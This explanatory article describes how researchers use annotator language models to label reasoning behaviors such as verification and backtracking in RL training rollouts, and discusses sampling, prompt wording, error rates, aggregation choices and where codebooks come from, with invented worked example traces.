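# Using language models to label behaviors in reasoning and tool-use rollouts

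## What is a behavior label on a rollout, and why let a language model assign it?

A behavior label is a tag, such as "verification" or "backtracking", that an annotator attaches to a passage in which a language model works on a problem. It describes how the model approached the problem, not whether the answer was right. Researchers who train models to reason collect these labels at intervals during training and plot how often each one occurs, to see whether the model has begun to check its work or give up on bad approaches. The annotator can be a person or a list of keywords, but in much of the work since 2025 it is a second language model, called the annotator model.

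### Training on the final answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model produces several attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. One complete attempt, from the first word to the final answer, is a *rollout*. The recorded text of a rollout is its *trace*, and the trace is all that an annotator gets to read. (The literature also has a second use of "rollout": DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applies it to a whole batch of 8,192 outputs.)

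An *outcome reward* scores the final answer and ignores the steps that led to it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 and −1, and deliberately left out any reward for code that runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many later studies tried to reproduce, also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but that reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

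A little arithmetic shows how little such a reward specifies. The training method in *DeepSeek-R1*, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 rollouts per question and gives rollout *i* the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and, leaving the format reward aside, earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That one number then applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. A correct rollout that contains a careful check and a correct rollout that guessed get the same number. If a habit of checking grows during training, it grows as a by-product, and the reward log will not show it.

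Researchers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training. When they give every checkpoint the same problems, the resulting sets of traces differ only because of how far training had progressed and random sampling. A plot of behavior over training compares these sets.

Many models can also call tools. In Feng and colleagues' setup, generation pauses when the model finishes a block of code, a sandboxed interpreter runs the code, and the output is added to the text before the model continues. The text that a tool returns is called an *observation*. It may be a number, an error message or a page of search results. Feng and colleagues excluded observations from the training loss because the model did not write them. An annotator also has to separate observations from the model's own text, because the behavior labels apply only to what the model wrote.

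### A labeled trace

In the following invented trace, the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 1000 that are multiples of 3 or 5 but not both.

| No. | Text | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First I need how many multiples of 3 and how many multiples of 5 there are up to 1000. | model | subgoal setting |
| 2 | That is 333 and 200, together 533. | model | none |
| 3 | Multiples of 15 sit in both groups. There are 66, so 533 − 66 = 467. | model | none |
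| 4 | Test this on 1 to 15. The formula gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, but only 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12 qualify, which is 6. | model | verification |
| 5 | The formula does not work. I'll drop it and count by program. | model | backtracking |
| 6 | `print(sum((n%3==0) != (n%5==0) for n in range(1, limit+1)))` | model (tool call) | none |
| 7 | `NameError: name 'limit' is not defined` | interpreter | observation |
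| 8 | The limit has no value yet. Set it to 1000 and run the same line. | model (with a second tool call) | tool-driven self-correction |
| 9 | `401` | interpreter | observation |
| 10 | By hand, the 66 shared multiples must leave both groups: 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401. Same number. The answer is 401. | model | verification |

*Subgoal setting* means naming an intermediate target before working on it. Segment 1 does this. Segment 2 does not qualify, because it computes the two counts without naming a target. *Verification* means checking an existing result against the problem, a constraint or a second method. Segment 4 tests the formula on a case small enough to list, and segment 10 confirms the program's output by a second route.

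*Backtracking* means explicitly abandoning an approach and trying another. It often comes right after a failed check, so the two are easy to confuse. The codebook (the written list of labels with their definitions and exclusion rules) in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts discovering the failure as verification and changing course as backtracking. The labels on segments 4 and 5 of the trace above follow this rule.

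*Tool-driven self-correction* is a revision the model makes because of a tool's output. In segment 8, the model repairs its code after the error message. This is not backtracking, because the model keeps its plan of counting with a program. The example is based on a real one from Feng and colleagues, whose model called a function, `greedy`, that was missing from its code and received a `NameError`. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and then produced a version that ran.

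### Why accuracy and length do not show the method

Every training run logs accuracy and response length, and early reports relied on both. Accuracy shows that the model got better but not how. Responses can get longer because the model is checking and backtracking more, but also for several other reasons. Zeng and colleagues found that one of their ten models, Mistral-7B-v0.1, produced long outputs that were, on inspection, incoherent text in mixed languages. For most of their Qwen2.5 models, responses grew longer with no rise in behaviors such as self-reflection.

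The optimizer itself can also lengthen responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced this to a term in GRPO that divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. For the wrong rollout from the earlier example, with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty is about 0.0012 per token if the rollout has 500 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 5,000. Because GRPO penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, wrong answers tend to get longer, regardless of what the model is learning about reasoning.

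Supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given solutions, can make length and accuracy diverge even more sharply. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a run in which average length on a coding benchmark rose from 987 to about 14,600 between steps 10 and 20, while accuracy fell from 38.4% to 14.8%.

Shorter responses are no easier to interpret. The model of Feng and colleagues ended training with responses about 40% shorter than at the start, while the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%. Someone who saw only the length curve might conclude that the model had stopped reasoning carefully. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, the trained model used about 35% fewer tokens per reasoning step than its base model on correct answers to competition problems, with a similar number of steps. An annotator model, GPT-5.4, labeled 5.3% of steps as verification before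 training and 8.1% after. If those labels are accurate, the model wrote less but used a larger share of its steps for checking, an increase that accuracy and length could not have revealed.

### People, keywords and annotator models

Human readers are the obvious choice and the reference for the other two. They can follow the mathematics and recognize that a line of algebra is a substitution back into the original equation. But a training run produces too many rollouts for people to read. The *Apriel-Reasoner* run completed 683,000 in its first 250 steps, which took about 36 hours. At five minutes per rollout, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 28 years to read them. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, with 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps, produced about 5.3 million outputs.

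Sampling reduces the reading considerably but still leaves a lot. Zeng and colleagues evaluated ten models every five steps, which gives 200 checkpoints over 100 steps. One person would need roughly 1,700 hours to read a hundred traces from each checkpoint, and any later change to a definition would mean reading them again. People also tire, miss things in long traces and disagree about borderline passages.

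Keyword lists are at the other extreme. A script can count words like "wait" and "recheck" in millions of traces at almost no cost, and it applies exactly the same rule every time. But it detects only words, so it can miss behaviors that are expressed differently. The invented trace above contains two verifications, a backtrack and a self-correction, but none of the keywords that Zeng and colleagues give as examples ("recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry", "however"). A script can just as easily count a behavior that isn't there. Liu and colleagues show a response that includes the phrase "increase k and check again", but the model is describing a loop in a search procedure, not reconsidering anything.

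Vocabulary also differs between model families. Among the phrases on Liu and colleagues' list, Llama models tended to use "think again", while "re-examine" and "verify again" appeared in Qwen2.5 outputs but never in DeepSeek outputs. Even with a long list, nearly all the matches may come from a single word. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used 17 terms, and "wait" accounted for about 97% of all hits in DeepSeek-R1 outputs. A model can also become far more accurate while almost never using that word. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 10.8% to 91.4% through reinforcement learning, though the starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. "Wait" occurred 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens of its output.

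Keyword trends differ between papers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the use of "wait" increased suddenly during training, while *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports substantially fewer reflection phrases after training than before in two small Qwen models. Both can be correct about the words. A model with tools can also move its checking out of prose and into code. *SRPO* (2025) describes a model that solved a problem in text and then, unprompted, wrote a program to verify the result. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), words like "re-check" became relatively less frequent between two training stages while "python" became more frequent, which the paper takes as a sign of more verification by code, and a count of reflective words alone would miss that.

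An annotator model costs more than keyword matching and less than human annotation, and it is meant to label traces by their meaning. It receives a trace with a set of definitions and returns labels. It can recognize a check that contains no keyword, and it can apply a rule such as the one that separates verification from backtracking. Researchers use one more because it can label thousands of traces without anyone having to read them than because of any demonstrated accuracy.

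A language model also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a response that searches for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. It tries 496, finds that it isn't divisible by 3, and moves on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labeled this as self-reflection, which Liu and colleagues count as a false label. But testing 496 against the condition might well qualify as verification under the definition given above. Whether a label is an error depends on the codebook, so an annotator's accuracy is always relative to particular definitions.

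### Two kinds of error

An annotator can miss a behavior that is present or label one that is absent. These two error rates vary independently, so each needs its own measure. *Sensitivity* is the share of true instances that the annotator labels. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the behavior that it leaves unlabeled.

Suppose 40 of 100 traces contain verification. The annotator labels 32 of those 40, and also 6 of the other 60, so its sensitivity is 32/40 = 0.80 and its specificity is 54/60 = 0.90. It reports verification in 38 traces, which is close to the true 40 only because the 8 missed instances and 6 false labels nearly cancel. With a different mix of traces, the errors might not cancel.

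Specificity matters most for rare behaviors. *Apriel-Reasoner* reports that subgoal setting made up 0.5% of steps before training and 1.4% after. If the annotator's specificity had fallen from 99.5% to 98.6% between the two sets of traces, false labels alone would have produced those figures, even if neither model had ever set a subgoal. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but an annotator with 98.6% specificity could be useless for this label.

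### What a rising curve depends on

A plotted rise in a behavior is evidence about the trained model only if the labeling method stayed the same. Researchers can control part of this. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026), for example, applied one fixed GPT-4o prompt to both sets of traces it compared. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) tracked behaviors over training with GPT-4o and definitions from Zeng and colleagues, which at least keeps its labels close in meaning to those used for the earlier curves.

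Even with a fixed prompt, the annotator's error rates can change during training because the traces change. Suppose that later checkpoints make their checks more explicit, raising the annotator's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95. With the same 40 true cases in 100 and the same 6 false labels, the annotator now reports 44 cases instead of 38, even though the model checks exactly as often as before. Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges can reverse trends that human labels show.

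Keyword counts have the same weakness, even though the counting rule never changes. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with one injected arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" followed within two sentences. Over one reinforcement learning run, such words separated errors from correct steps more reliably but also became more common overall, so a "wait" carried different information late in the run than it did early on.

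The distortion can also hide a behavior. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained a small Qwen model on a number puzzle. At first the model wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Late in training, it tried one combination after another until one fitted, without commenting on those it rejected. An annotator that recognizes verification by such comments would report a decline, even though the model was still discarding wrong candidates.

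## How does a labeling pipeline turn a trace into a count?

Each point on a behavior curve takes five steps to produce. Researchers sample rollouts from a checkpoint, choose the unit of text to label, send the text to the annotator model with instructions, extract the labels from its reply, and combine them into one number. They repeat these steps for each checkpoint. Papers that use the same behavior names often make different choices at these steps, so their numbers can mean different things.

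### From rollout to number

The first step is sampling. Every checkpoint should get the same problems and settings, including the token limit and the temperature (how randomly the model picks each next token). Gandhi and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues allowed about 16,000 in their evaluations. If the limit cuts off a response before the model checks its work, the annotator can't label that check. In Zeng and colleagues' main accuracy table, most base-model scores come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, while the trained models sampled at temperature 1.0. That may be acceptable for accuracy, but a behavior comparison set up this way would mix the effects of training and temperature.

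The second step is to choose the unit, which can be a whole trace, a step within it, or a single instance of a behavior. Using steps requires splitting the trace, and because reasoning text has no natural step boundaries, the choice of where to split it also affects the result.

Third, the annotator receives the text with a prompt that contains definitions, usually some examples, and the required answer format. Fourth, a script parses the reply. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which labels the reasoning of agents on machine-learning engineering tasks, requires a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) with exactly three whole numbers, one each for strategic exploration, parametric refinement and error fixing. The annotator must write 0 for a behavior that doesn't occur, so that the script can distinguish "none found" from "no answer".

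How the pipeline handles failed replies affects the count. Suppose 400 of 1,000 traces contain verification and the annotator labels them perfectly, but 50 of its replies are cut off or malformed. Long traces are more likely to cause these failures and may also contain verification more often, so suppose 40 of the 50 affected traces contain it. Counting failed replies as zeros gives 360/1,000, or 36%. Dropping them gives 360/950, or 37.9%. Both are below the true 40%, and the gap would change if the failure rate changed during training. It helps to rerun failed replies and report how many still fail.

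The last step is to aggregate the labels. A researcher can report the mean number of instances per trace, the share of traces with at least one instance (the presence rate), or the share of steps with a given label.

### Four questions about each Countdown rollout

Several later pipelines adapt the one that Gandhi and colleagues published in March 2025. The researchers wanted to know why two models of similar size improved so differently under the same training. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

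They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, sampling four rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then answered four questions about each rollout they analyzed, one per behavior. The behaviors were verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and *backward chaining*, which means starting from the desired result and working out what would produce it.

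Each question included examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. The annotator had to report the number of distinct occurrences. It ran at temperature 0 and could write at most 512 tokens. The published curves show the average of these counts.

Because each behavior has its own question, a sentence can count toward more than one behavior. If a model rejects a candidate every 20 tokens, a 1,024-token trace contains about 50 checks, and the annotator could not copy them all into a 512-token reply before adding them up. For traces with many checks, the count is probably closer to an estimate.

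Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose, as did its verification and backtracking counts over the same period. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama finished at about 30% and showed little of any of the four behaviors throughout. Before training, Qwen already scored higher on all four behaviors than both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times Qwen's size.

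### Adding the behaviors before training

These curves show that the behaviors and the improvement occurred together. To test whether the behaviors helped cause the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on example solutions, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 Countdown problems for each of five datasets. One dataset used only backtracking, three each paired it with one other behavior (verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining), and the fifth used all four. The instructions prohibited any behavior not intended for the dataset. Each dataset had 1,000 solutions for fine-tuning and 200 for evaluation.

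Priming with backtracking greatly improved both models, and the primed Llama matched Qwen's performance. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But each of the latter two persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone.

Two control datasets tested whether any priming that produced longer responses would have worked. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other had placeholder tokens that matched the length of the all-behaviors examples. With either, Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming. Another dataset kept the four behaviors but contained only wrong solutions. Llama did as well with it as with correct solutions, which suggests that it learned how to work through problems from the examples and did not need their solutions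 to be correct.

The priming experiment is stronger evidence than the curves because its main outcome is accuracy on Countdown, which a program can check, so GPT-4o-mini's mistakes could not have produced the difference between primed and control models. Those mistakes could still affect the finding about which behaviors increased or decreased afterwards. Since all five datasets contained backtracking, the experiment can't show whether verification would have been enough without it.

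A further experiment used the labels to select training data. Qwen-2.5-32B labeled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and the labels showed that backtracking and verification were rare. Gandhi and colleagues then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens from one of the collections, OpenWebMath, one rich in the behaviors and the other with as little of them as possible. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets in question-thought-answer format. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the rich set and then reinforcement learning, while the version trained on the other set improved little.

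The main text says that rewriting preserved the behaviors naturally present in each document. According to the appendix, though, the rewriting instructions explicitly asked for the target behaviors only for the rich set. Part of the difference between the rich and control sets may therefore come from the rewriting model rather than the original documents. The result still supports the claim that training text with these behaviors helps, but it is weaker evidence that selecting existing documents would be enough.

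### SimpleRL-Zoo: the share of responses

Later the same month, Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, using GPT-4o to annotate traces from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They replaced backward chaining, which they considered irrelevant to their task, with *enumeration*, or working through all the cases. They also used one prompt for all the behaviors and reported the share of responses containing each behavior instead of average counts, so a response with one check counts as much in their curves as a response with ten.

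The models changed in different ways:

- In Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, the share of responses with subgoal setting grew by a factor of four to five, and verification and enumeration also increased.
- In DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, enumeration and verification grew by a factor of about three to four from low starting levels.
- Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B showed all the behaviors from the beginning and changed little.
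- Mistral-7B-v0.1 stayed low throughout.

The most striking rise was in Mistral-Small-24B, where verification and backtracking went from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%, and accuracy on the same benchmark went from 11.6% to 36.6%. Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging from scratch, but the starting point may exaggerate the change. One base-model response printed in the paper stops right after "Step-by-step solution:", so it contains no reasoning to check. If many base responses were like this, part of the rise came from the model learning to write out a solution at all.

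The pipeline's counts also differed from keyword counts. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the keyword rate stayed low and nearly flat during training, while the share of responses that GPT-4o labeled as showing the behaviors rose clearly. Zeng and colleagues read the labeled responses and attributed the gap to behaviors expressed without the keywords, but that reading does not establish GPT-4o's error rate.

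### A prompt that looks for good behavior

The prompt used for these curves tells the annotator to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". It also encourages the annotator to report useful behaviors not on the list, such as creative analogies. The annotator returns a list of behavior names with an example of each, or an empty list if it finds none.

Because this wording tells the annotator to look actively for a behavior, the annotator will probably accept weaker evidence of it, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. The prompt also contains no examples of things that shouldn't count. Suppose that after training 35% of responses really contain verification, and that the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75. It would report verification in 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.25, or about 50%, of responses. These error rates are invented, but they show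 that a reported 50% could come from a much lower true rate.

GPT-4o found almost no verification or backtracking in the responses of the base model, Mistral-Small-24B, so it must have applied very few of those labels falsely. The rate of false labels may have risen once the responses contained more reasoning that could be mistaken for a check.

The word "beneficial" is a separate problem because it requires the annotator to judge quality. An annotator could reasonably leave out a check that led nowhere, or count checks more readily in a solution that looks correct. In the second case, the behavior count would rise with accuracy even if the model checked its work no more often than before.

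The open-ended list also makes parsing harder. If the annotator returns "self-checking", someone has to decide whether that counts as verification. If the annotator doesn't mention backtracking, we can't tell whether it judged backtracking absent or overlooked it. A neutral prompt would contain a question about each behavior by name and present "no" as an equally acceptable answer.

### Later designs

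*Latent Reward Steering* prompts GPT-4o to return true or false for each of five behaviors, with a short piece of evidence for every "true" and an empty string for every "false". The prompt also tells GPT-4o to ignore whether the final answer is correct, except where the trace itself checks a result against the problem. The paper compared 398 pairs of traces, each with one trace generated under an intervention on the model's internal states and one without it. The share of traces labeled with course correction was 20 percentage points higher with the intervention, and the share labeled with solution verification was 10 points higher. The evidence strings make the labels easier to check, especially if the prompt requires exact quotations, because a script can then confirm that each quotation occurs in the trace, though not that it supports the label.

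*Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behavior once per response, so a response that sets three subgoals adds one to the count. Each count is therefore the number of responses that contain the behavior, not the number of times it occurs. Dividing it by the total number of responses gives the presence rate.

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, have the annotator extract each distinct instance of backtracking as an excerpt, following rules about what counts. They studied abductive reasoning, which is inference from evidence to its best explanation. Traces from their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged a backtracking score of 0.69 before training, 0.93 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 1.09 when the reward also covered how the model used the evidence.

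Excerpts let a reader inspect every instance behind a total, but they don't make the annotator independent of the training. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judgments determined part of the reward and also produced the later behavior scores. Backtracking itself earned no reward, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

*Apriel-Reasoner* differs most from the other pipelines. GPT-5.4 first splits the trace into steps, copying the text exactly, so a script can check that the joined steps reproduce the original. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 gives each step exactly one of eight labels. Four are the behaviors taken from Gandhi and colleagues, and the others cover problem setup, ordinary forward reasoning, the final answer and non-productive text.

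The definitions include exclusion rules that help with borderline cases. For example, rewriting an expression counts as forward reasoning, not backward chaining. Each step gets only one label, which prevents double counting but loses information when a step does two things.

After labeling a step, the annotator must check whether the step's conclusion appeared earlier. If it did, the annotator relabels the step as non-productive, even if it looks like verification. This rule can conflict with the prompt's definition of a non-productive step, which excludes steps that add new verification, because a successful check usually ends with a result the model already had. Non-productive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2% after training, and backtracking rose slightly from 5.6% to 6.4%. Some of the steps counted as non-productive may have been real checks that confirmed an answer.

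### One trace, three results

Here is an invented solution to the Countdown puzzle above. The third column gives the labels from asking about each behavior separately, and the fourth gives one label per step under the *Apriel-Reasoner* rules.

| No. | Text | Separate questions | One label per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 is 4 × 8, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | subgoal setting, backward chaining | backward chaining |
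| 2 | 30 − 25 − 3 is 2. | none | forward reasoning |
| 3 | 2 is not 8. | verification | verification |
| 4 | Subtracting the 3 was wrong. Add it instead: 30 − 25 + 3 is 8. | backtracking | backtracking |
| 5 | Then 8 × 4 is 32. | none | forward reasoning |
| 6 | That hits the target and uses every number once. | verification | verification |
| 7 | Check again: 30 − 25 is 5, plus 3 is 8, times 4 is 32. | verification | non-productive |
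| 8 | The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. | none | final answer |

The three schemes return these numbers:

| Behavior | Distinct instances | Present in the trace? | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| verification | 3 | yes | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| backtracking | 1 | yes | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| subgoal setting | 1 | yes | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| backward chaining | 1 | yes | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

Subgoal setting disappears in the last column because step 1 can have only one label. Step 7 counts as a third verification in the first scheme but not in the last, because its results appeared earlier.

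Suppose that a later checkpoint writes the same solution without step 7. The number of verifications falls from 3 to 2, the presence rate doesn't change, and the share of steps rises from 25% to 28.6% (2 of 7). The same small change in the model's behavior appears as a decline, no change or an increase, depending on the measure, even though the annotator followed its instructions each time.

Step shares also depend on how the annotator divides the trace. If the annotator joins steps 2 and 3 of the original trace and labels the combined step as forward reasoning, verification makes up only 1 of 7 steps, or 14.3%. Two step shares may therefore differ partly because of where the annotator drew the boundaries.

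### Choosing what to report

Presence rates are useful when a behavior is new or rare, but not once nearly every trace contains it. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) had this problem because its starting model already backtracked in every response. It used Zeng and colleagues' prompt with gpt-4.1-mini, but reported each behavior as a share of all the behaviors found.

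The behaviors' shares of the total must add up to 100%, so a change in one behavior's count changes the other behaviors' shares. Suppose an average response contains 4 backtracks, 4 verifications and 2 subgoals. If training reduces the backtracks to 2 and leaves the rest alone, verification rises from 40% to 50% of the total. A reader could easily conclude that the model now verifies more, even though the average is still 4 verifications per response.

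Average counts avoid this, but they can hide how the instances are distributed. The average score of 1.09 in *CEDAR-GRPO* could mean that almost every trace backtracks once, or that a fifth of the traces backtrack five or six times. Counts also tend to grow with the length of the response. Publishing more than one number helps, and *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives both ratios and raw occurrence counts for the four behaviors.

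Each of these numbers also needs a margin of error, which can come out too small if every response is treated as independent. The 480 responses in the length-reward study came from 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, and attempts at the same problem tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.3, the 480 responses would carry about as much information as 480 / (1 + 15 × 0.3), or 87, independent ones. For a presence rate near 50%, the standard error would then be about 5.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. Sampling more problems would reduce it much faster than sampling more attempts at the same 30.

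## Where do the label definitions come from?

In qualitative research, *deductive* coding means defining the categories before reading the material, and *inductive* coding means reading first and naming the patterns that recur. Most of the behavior curves described so far are deductive because they use the four behaviors from Gandhi and colleagues or a variation on them. Other researchers have built their lists from traces or from published descriptions of agents. The origin of a list matters because an annotator counts only the behaviors in its codebook.

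### What four behaviors leave out

Gandhi and colleagues chose verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining partly because these behaviors are easy to identify. This is sensible because an annotator model will probably label obvious behaviors more consistently than subtle ones. But a reader can spot some behaviors, such as repeatedly evaluating the same quantity without progress, only by comparing distant parts of a trace. Others, such as applying the wrong physical theory, take subject knowledge to recognize. The four behaviors also come from work on number puzzles, so none of them covers doubting a website or rewriting a failed search query.

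Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured part of this loss in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*. They used behavior labels to guess which of two models had written a trace, once with Gandhi and colleagues' list and once with labels drawn from the traces. The labels from the traces were 11.7% more accurate on average at telling Qwen3-32B from its smaller versions. Gandhi and colleagues' list did about as well only for some model pairs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

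The new labels included behaviors that few people would have listed in advance. Two text-only models wrote out the structural formulas of molecules to examine their bonds. A model whose reasoning training used only code wrote Python functions in 20% of its solutions to math problems and worked through them by hand. But the comparison somewhat favors the new labels because there were more of them. In one experiment, each run of the method produced about 18, and a classifier can do more with 18 labels than with four.

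### Labels from open-ended reading

The most direct inductive method is for people to read traces and describe what they see. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, did this with 1,150 traces, which came from five models working on the same 230 Python tasks. The work had four steps:

1. Two annotators, each with more than five years of programming experience, read 725 traces from 145 of the tasks. They attached short descriptive phrases to sentences, paragraphs or longer sections.
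2. They grouped similar phrases into "reasoning actions" and went back to the traces to refine the groups. An arbitrator helped settle disagreements.
3. Each annotator then labeled the other 425 traces independently and set aside any trace that did not fit.
4. With the arbitrator, they reviewed those traces and added one action, style check.

The final list has 15 actions in four phases, from gathering requirements to reflection. Several of the actions, such as recognizing an ambiguity in the request, recalling how a library works and writing unit tests, do not match any of the four behaviors.

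Halim and colleagues set the size of the first sample with a standard formula for estimating percentages, but a sample of that size can miss rare behaviors, so the second round of reading was a useful safeguard. If a behavior occurs in only 2 of the 230 tasks, the chance that both tasks are among the 85 left out is roughly (85/230) × (84/229), or 14%.

Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, needed a list of step types so that they could stop a model's reasoning once it had done enough checking. They took 100 traces of math problems from two models and split them into 6,897 steps. GPT-4o-mini suggested a type for each step, with no list to choose from. It produced 162 different labels for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 179 for QwQ-32B. The researchers merged these by hand into 13 types.

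Merging raw labels into types involves judgment. In the published examples, the raw label "Confirmation" falls under verification for the DeepSeek model but under "self-talk" for QwQ-32B. The steps behind the label may well have differed between the models, but the paper does not explain the decision. Anyone who applies the 13 types to new traces has to guess where a confirming remark belongs.

### Labels that tell two models apart

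Chen and colleagues' own method also has a model propose the labels, but it keeps only differences. It compares two models at a time, and Llama-3.3-70B does the reading:

1. The annotator model reads two traces of the same question, one from each model, and describes how the reasoning differs. These descriptions become the first labels.
2. It applies the labels to a batch of 40 further pairs.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict from the labels which model wrote a trace.
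4. The researchers try this classifier on new pairs. When it guesses wrong, the annotator model reads the misclassified pair and proposes additional labels.
5. The process ends after 20 consecutive rounds without a new label, or when it reaches a fixed limit on the number of samples.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 24,444 traces from 12 models. They gave the models code names such as "Omelet" so that the annotator could not rely on prior associations with names like Phi-4.

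The results vary only a little with the random seed. Five runs on the same pair of models, each with a different seed, produced 93 labels in total. These fell into 17 groups by meaning, and most groups contained labels from at least four of the five runs.

A list made this way is incomplete by design, because the process can end as soon as the labels separate the two models, even if other differences remain, and it isn't designed to find behaviors that both models show equally often. The method would be a good way to discover what changed between the first and last checkpoints of a training run. Measuring the size of the change would require fresh traces, because the labels are chosen for showing a difference in the original ones. The method is also less open-ended than it sounds. Chen and colleagues criticize fixed lists like that of Gandhi and colleagues, but their own prompt for proposing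 new labels uses the same four behaviors as examples.

### Grouping sentences before naming them

Clustering reverses the order. An algorithm groups similar sentences, and someone names the groups afterwards. The result depends on what counts as similar.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) treats two sentences as similar if they produce similar activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The researchers collected 430,122 sentences from traces on 12,102 exam-style questions and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a list of 5 to 50 features and reconstruct each average from at most three of them. For each feature, o4-mini read the 100 sentences that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random ones from the same cluster, then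 wrote a title and a description, including what the category excludes.

The clusters are fairly stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one autoencoder five times, 93.3% of the features matched between runs on average. The names are less certain. A person named 15 clusters without seeing the titles o4-mini had given them, and 8 names matched exactly, 6 partly and 1 not at all. In one case the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini had "Applying Known Formulas". Both may describe the sentences in the cluster, but an annotator given only the title would label a use of the quadratic formula as "Applying Known Formulas" and not as "Calculate physical properties".

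This method also requires access to the model's internals. Venhoff and colleagues built a separate taxonomy for each of nine models, but following a behavior over training would require using the same categories for every checkpoint. The categories lean toward mathematics, even though the questions covered many subjects.

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) based its labels only on how sentences begin. The team collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks and took the first three words of every sentence. They kept an opening if it occurred in at least 100 traces and at least three datasets and if all three words were among the 2,000 most common, which left 5,464 openings. A language encoder turned each opening into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped the vectors. Lee and colleagues tried every number of groups from 6 to 11 and chose seven because those groups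 agreed best with the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A script can then label the whole collection in under two minutes by looking up each opening in a table, without a model reading the traces.

The seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators, are initiating, qualifying, grounding, inferring, hypothesizing, backtracking and constraining. There is no verification operator, and "let me verify" belongs to initiating, as does "let me think". In a labeled trace in the paper, the sentence "Wait, but let me double-check my calculations" counts as backtracking, and the recalculation that follows counts as grounding.

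The backtracking operator also covers different behavior from backtracking in the other studies, so the rates are not directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined 1,294 of these events in answers to graduate-level science questions. In 85.4%, the answering model was rechecking a single calculation or fact, and in only 1.6% did it abandon its strategy. Few of these events would meet Gandhi and colleagues' definition of backtracking, which requires giving up an approach.

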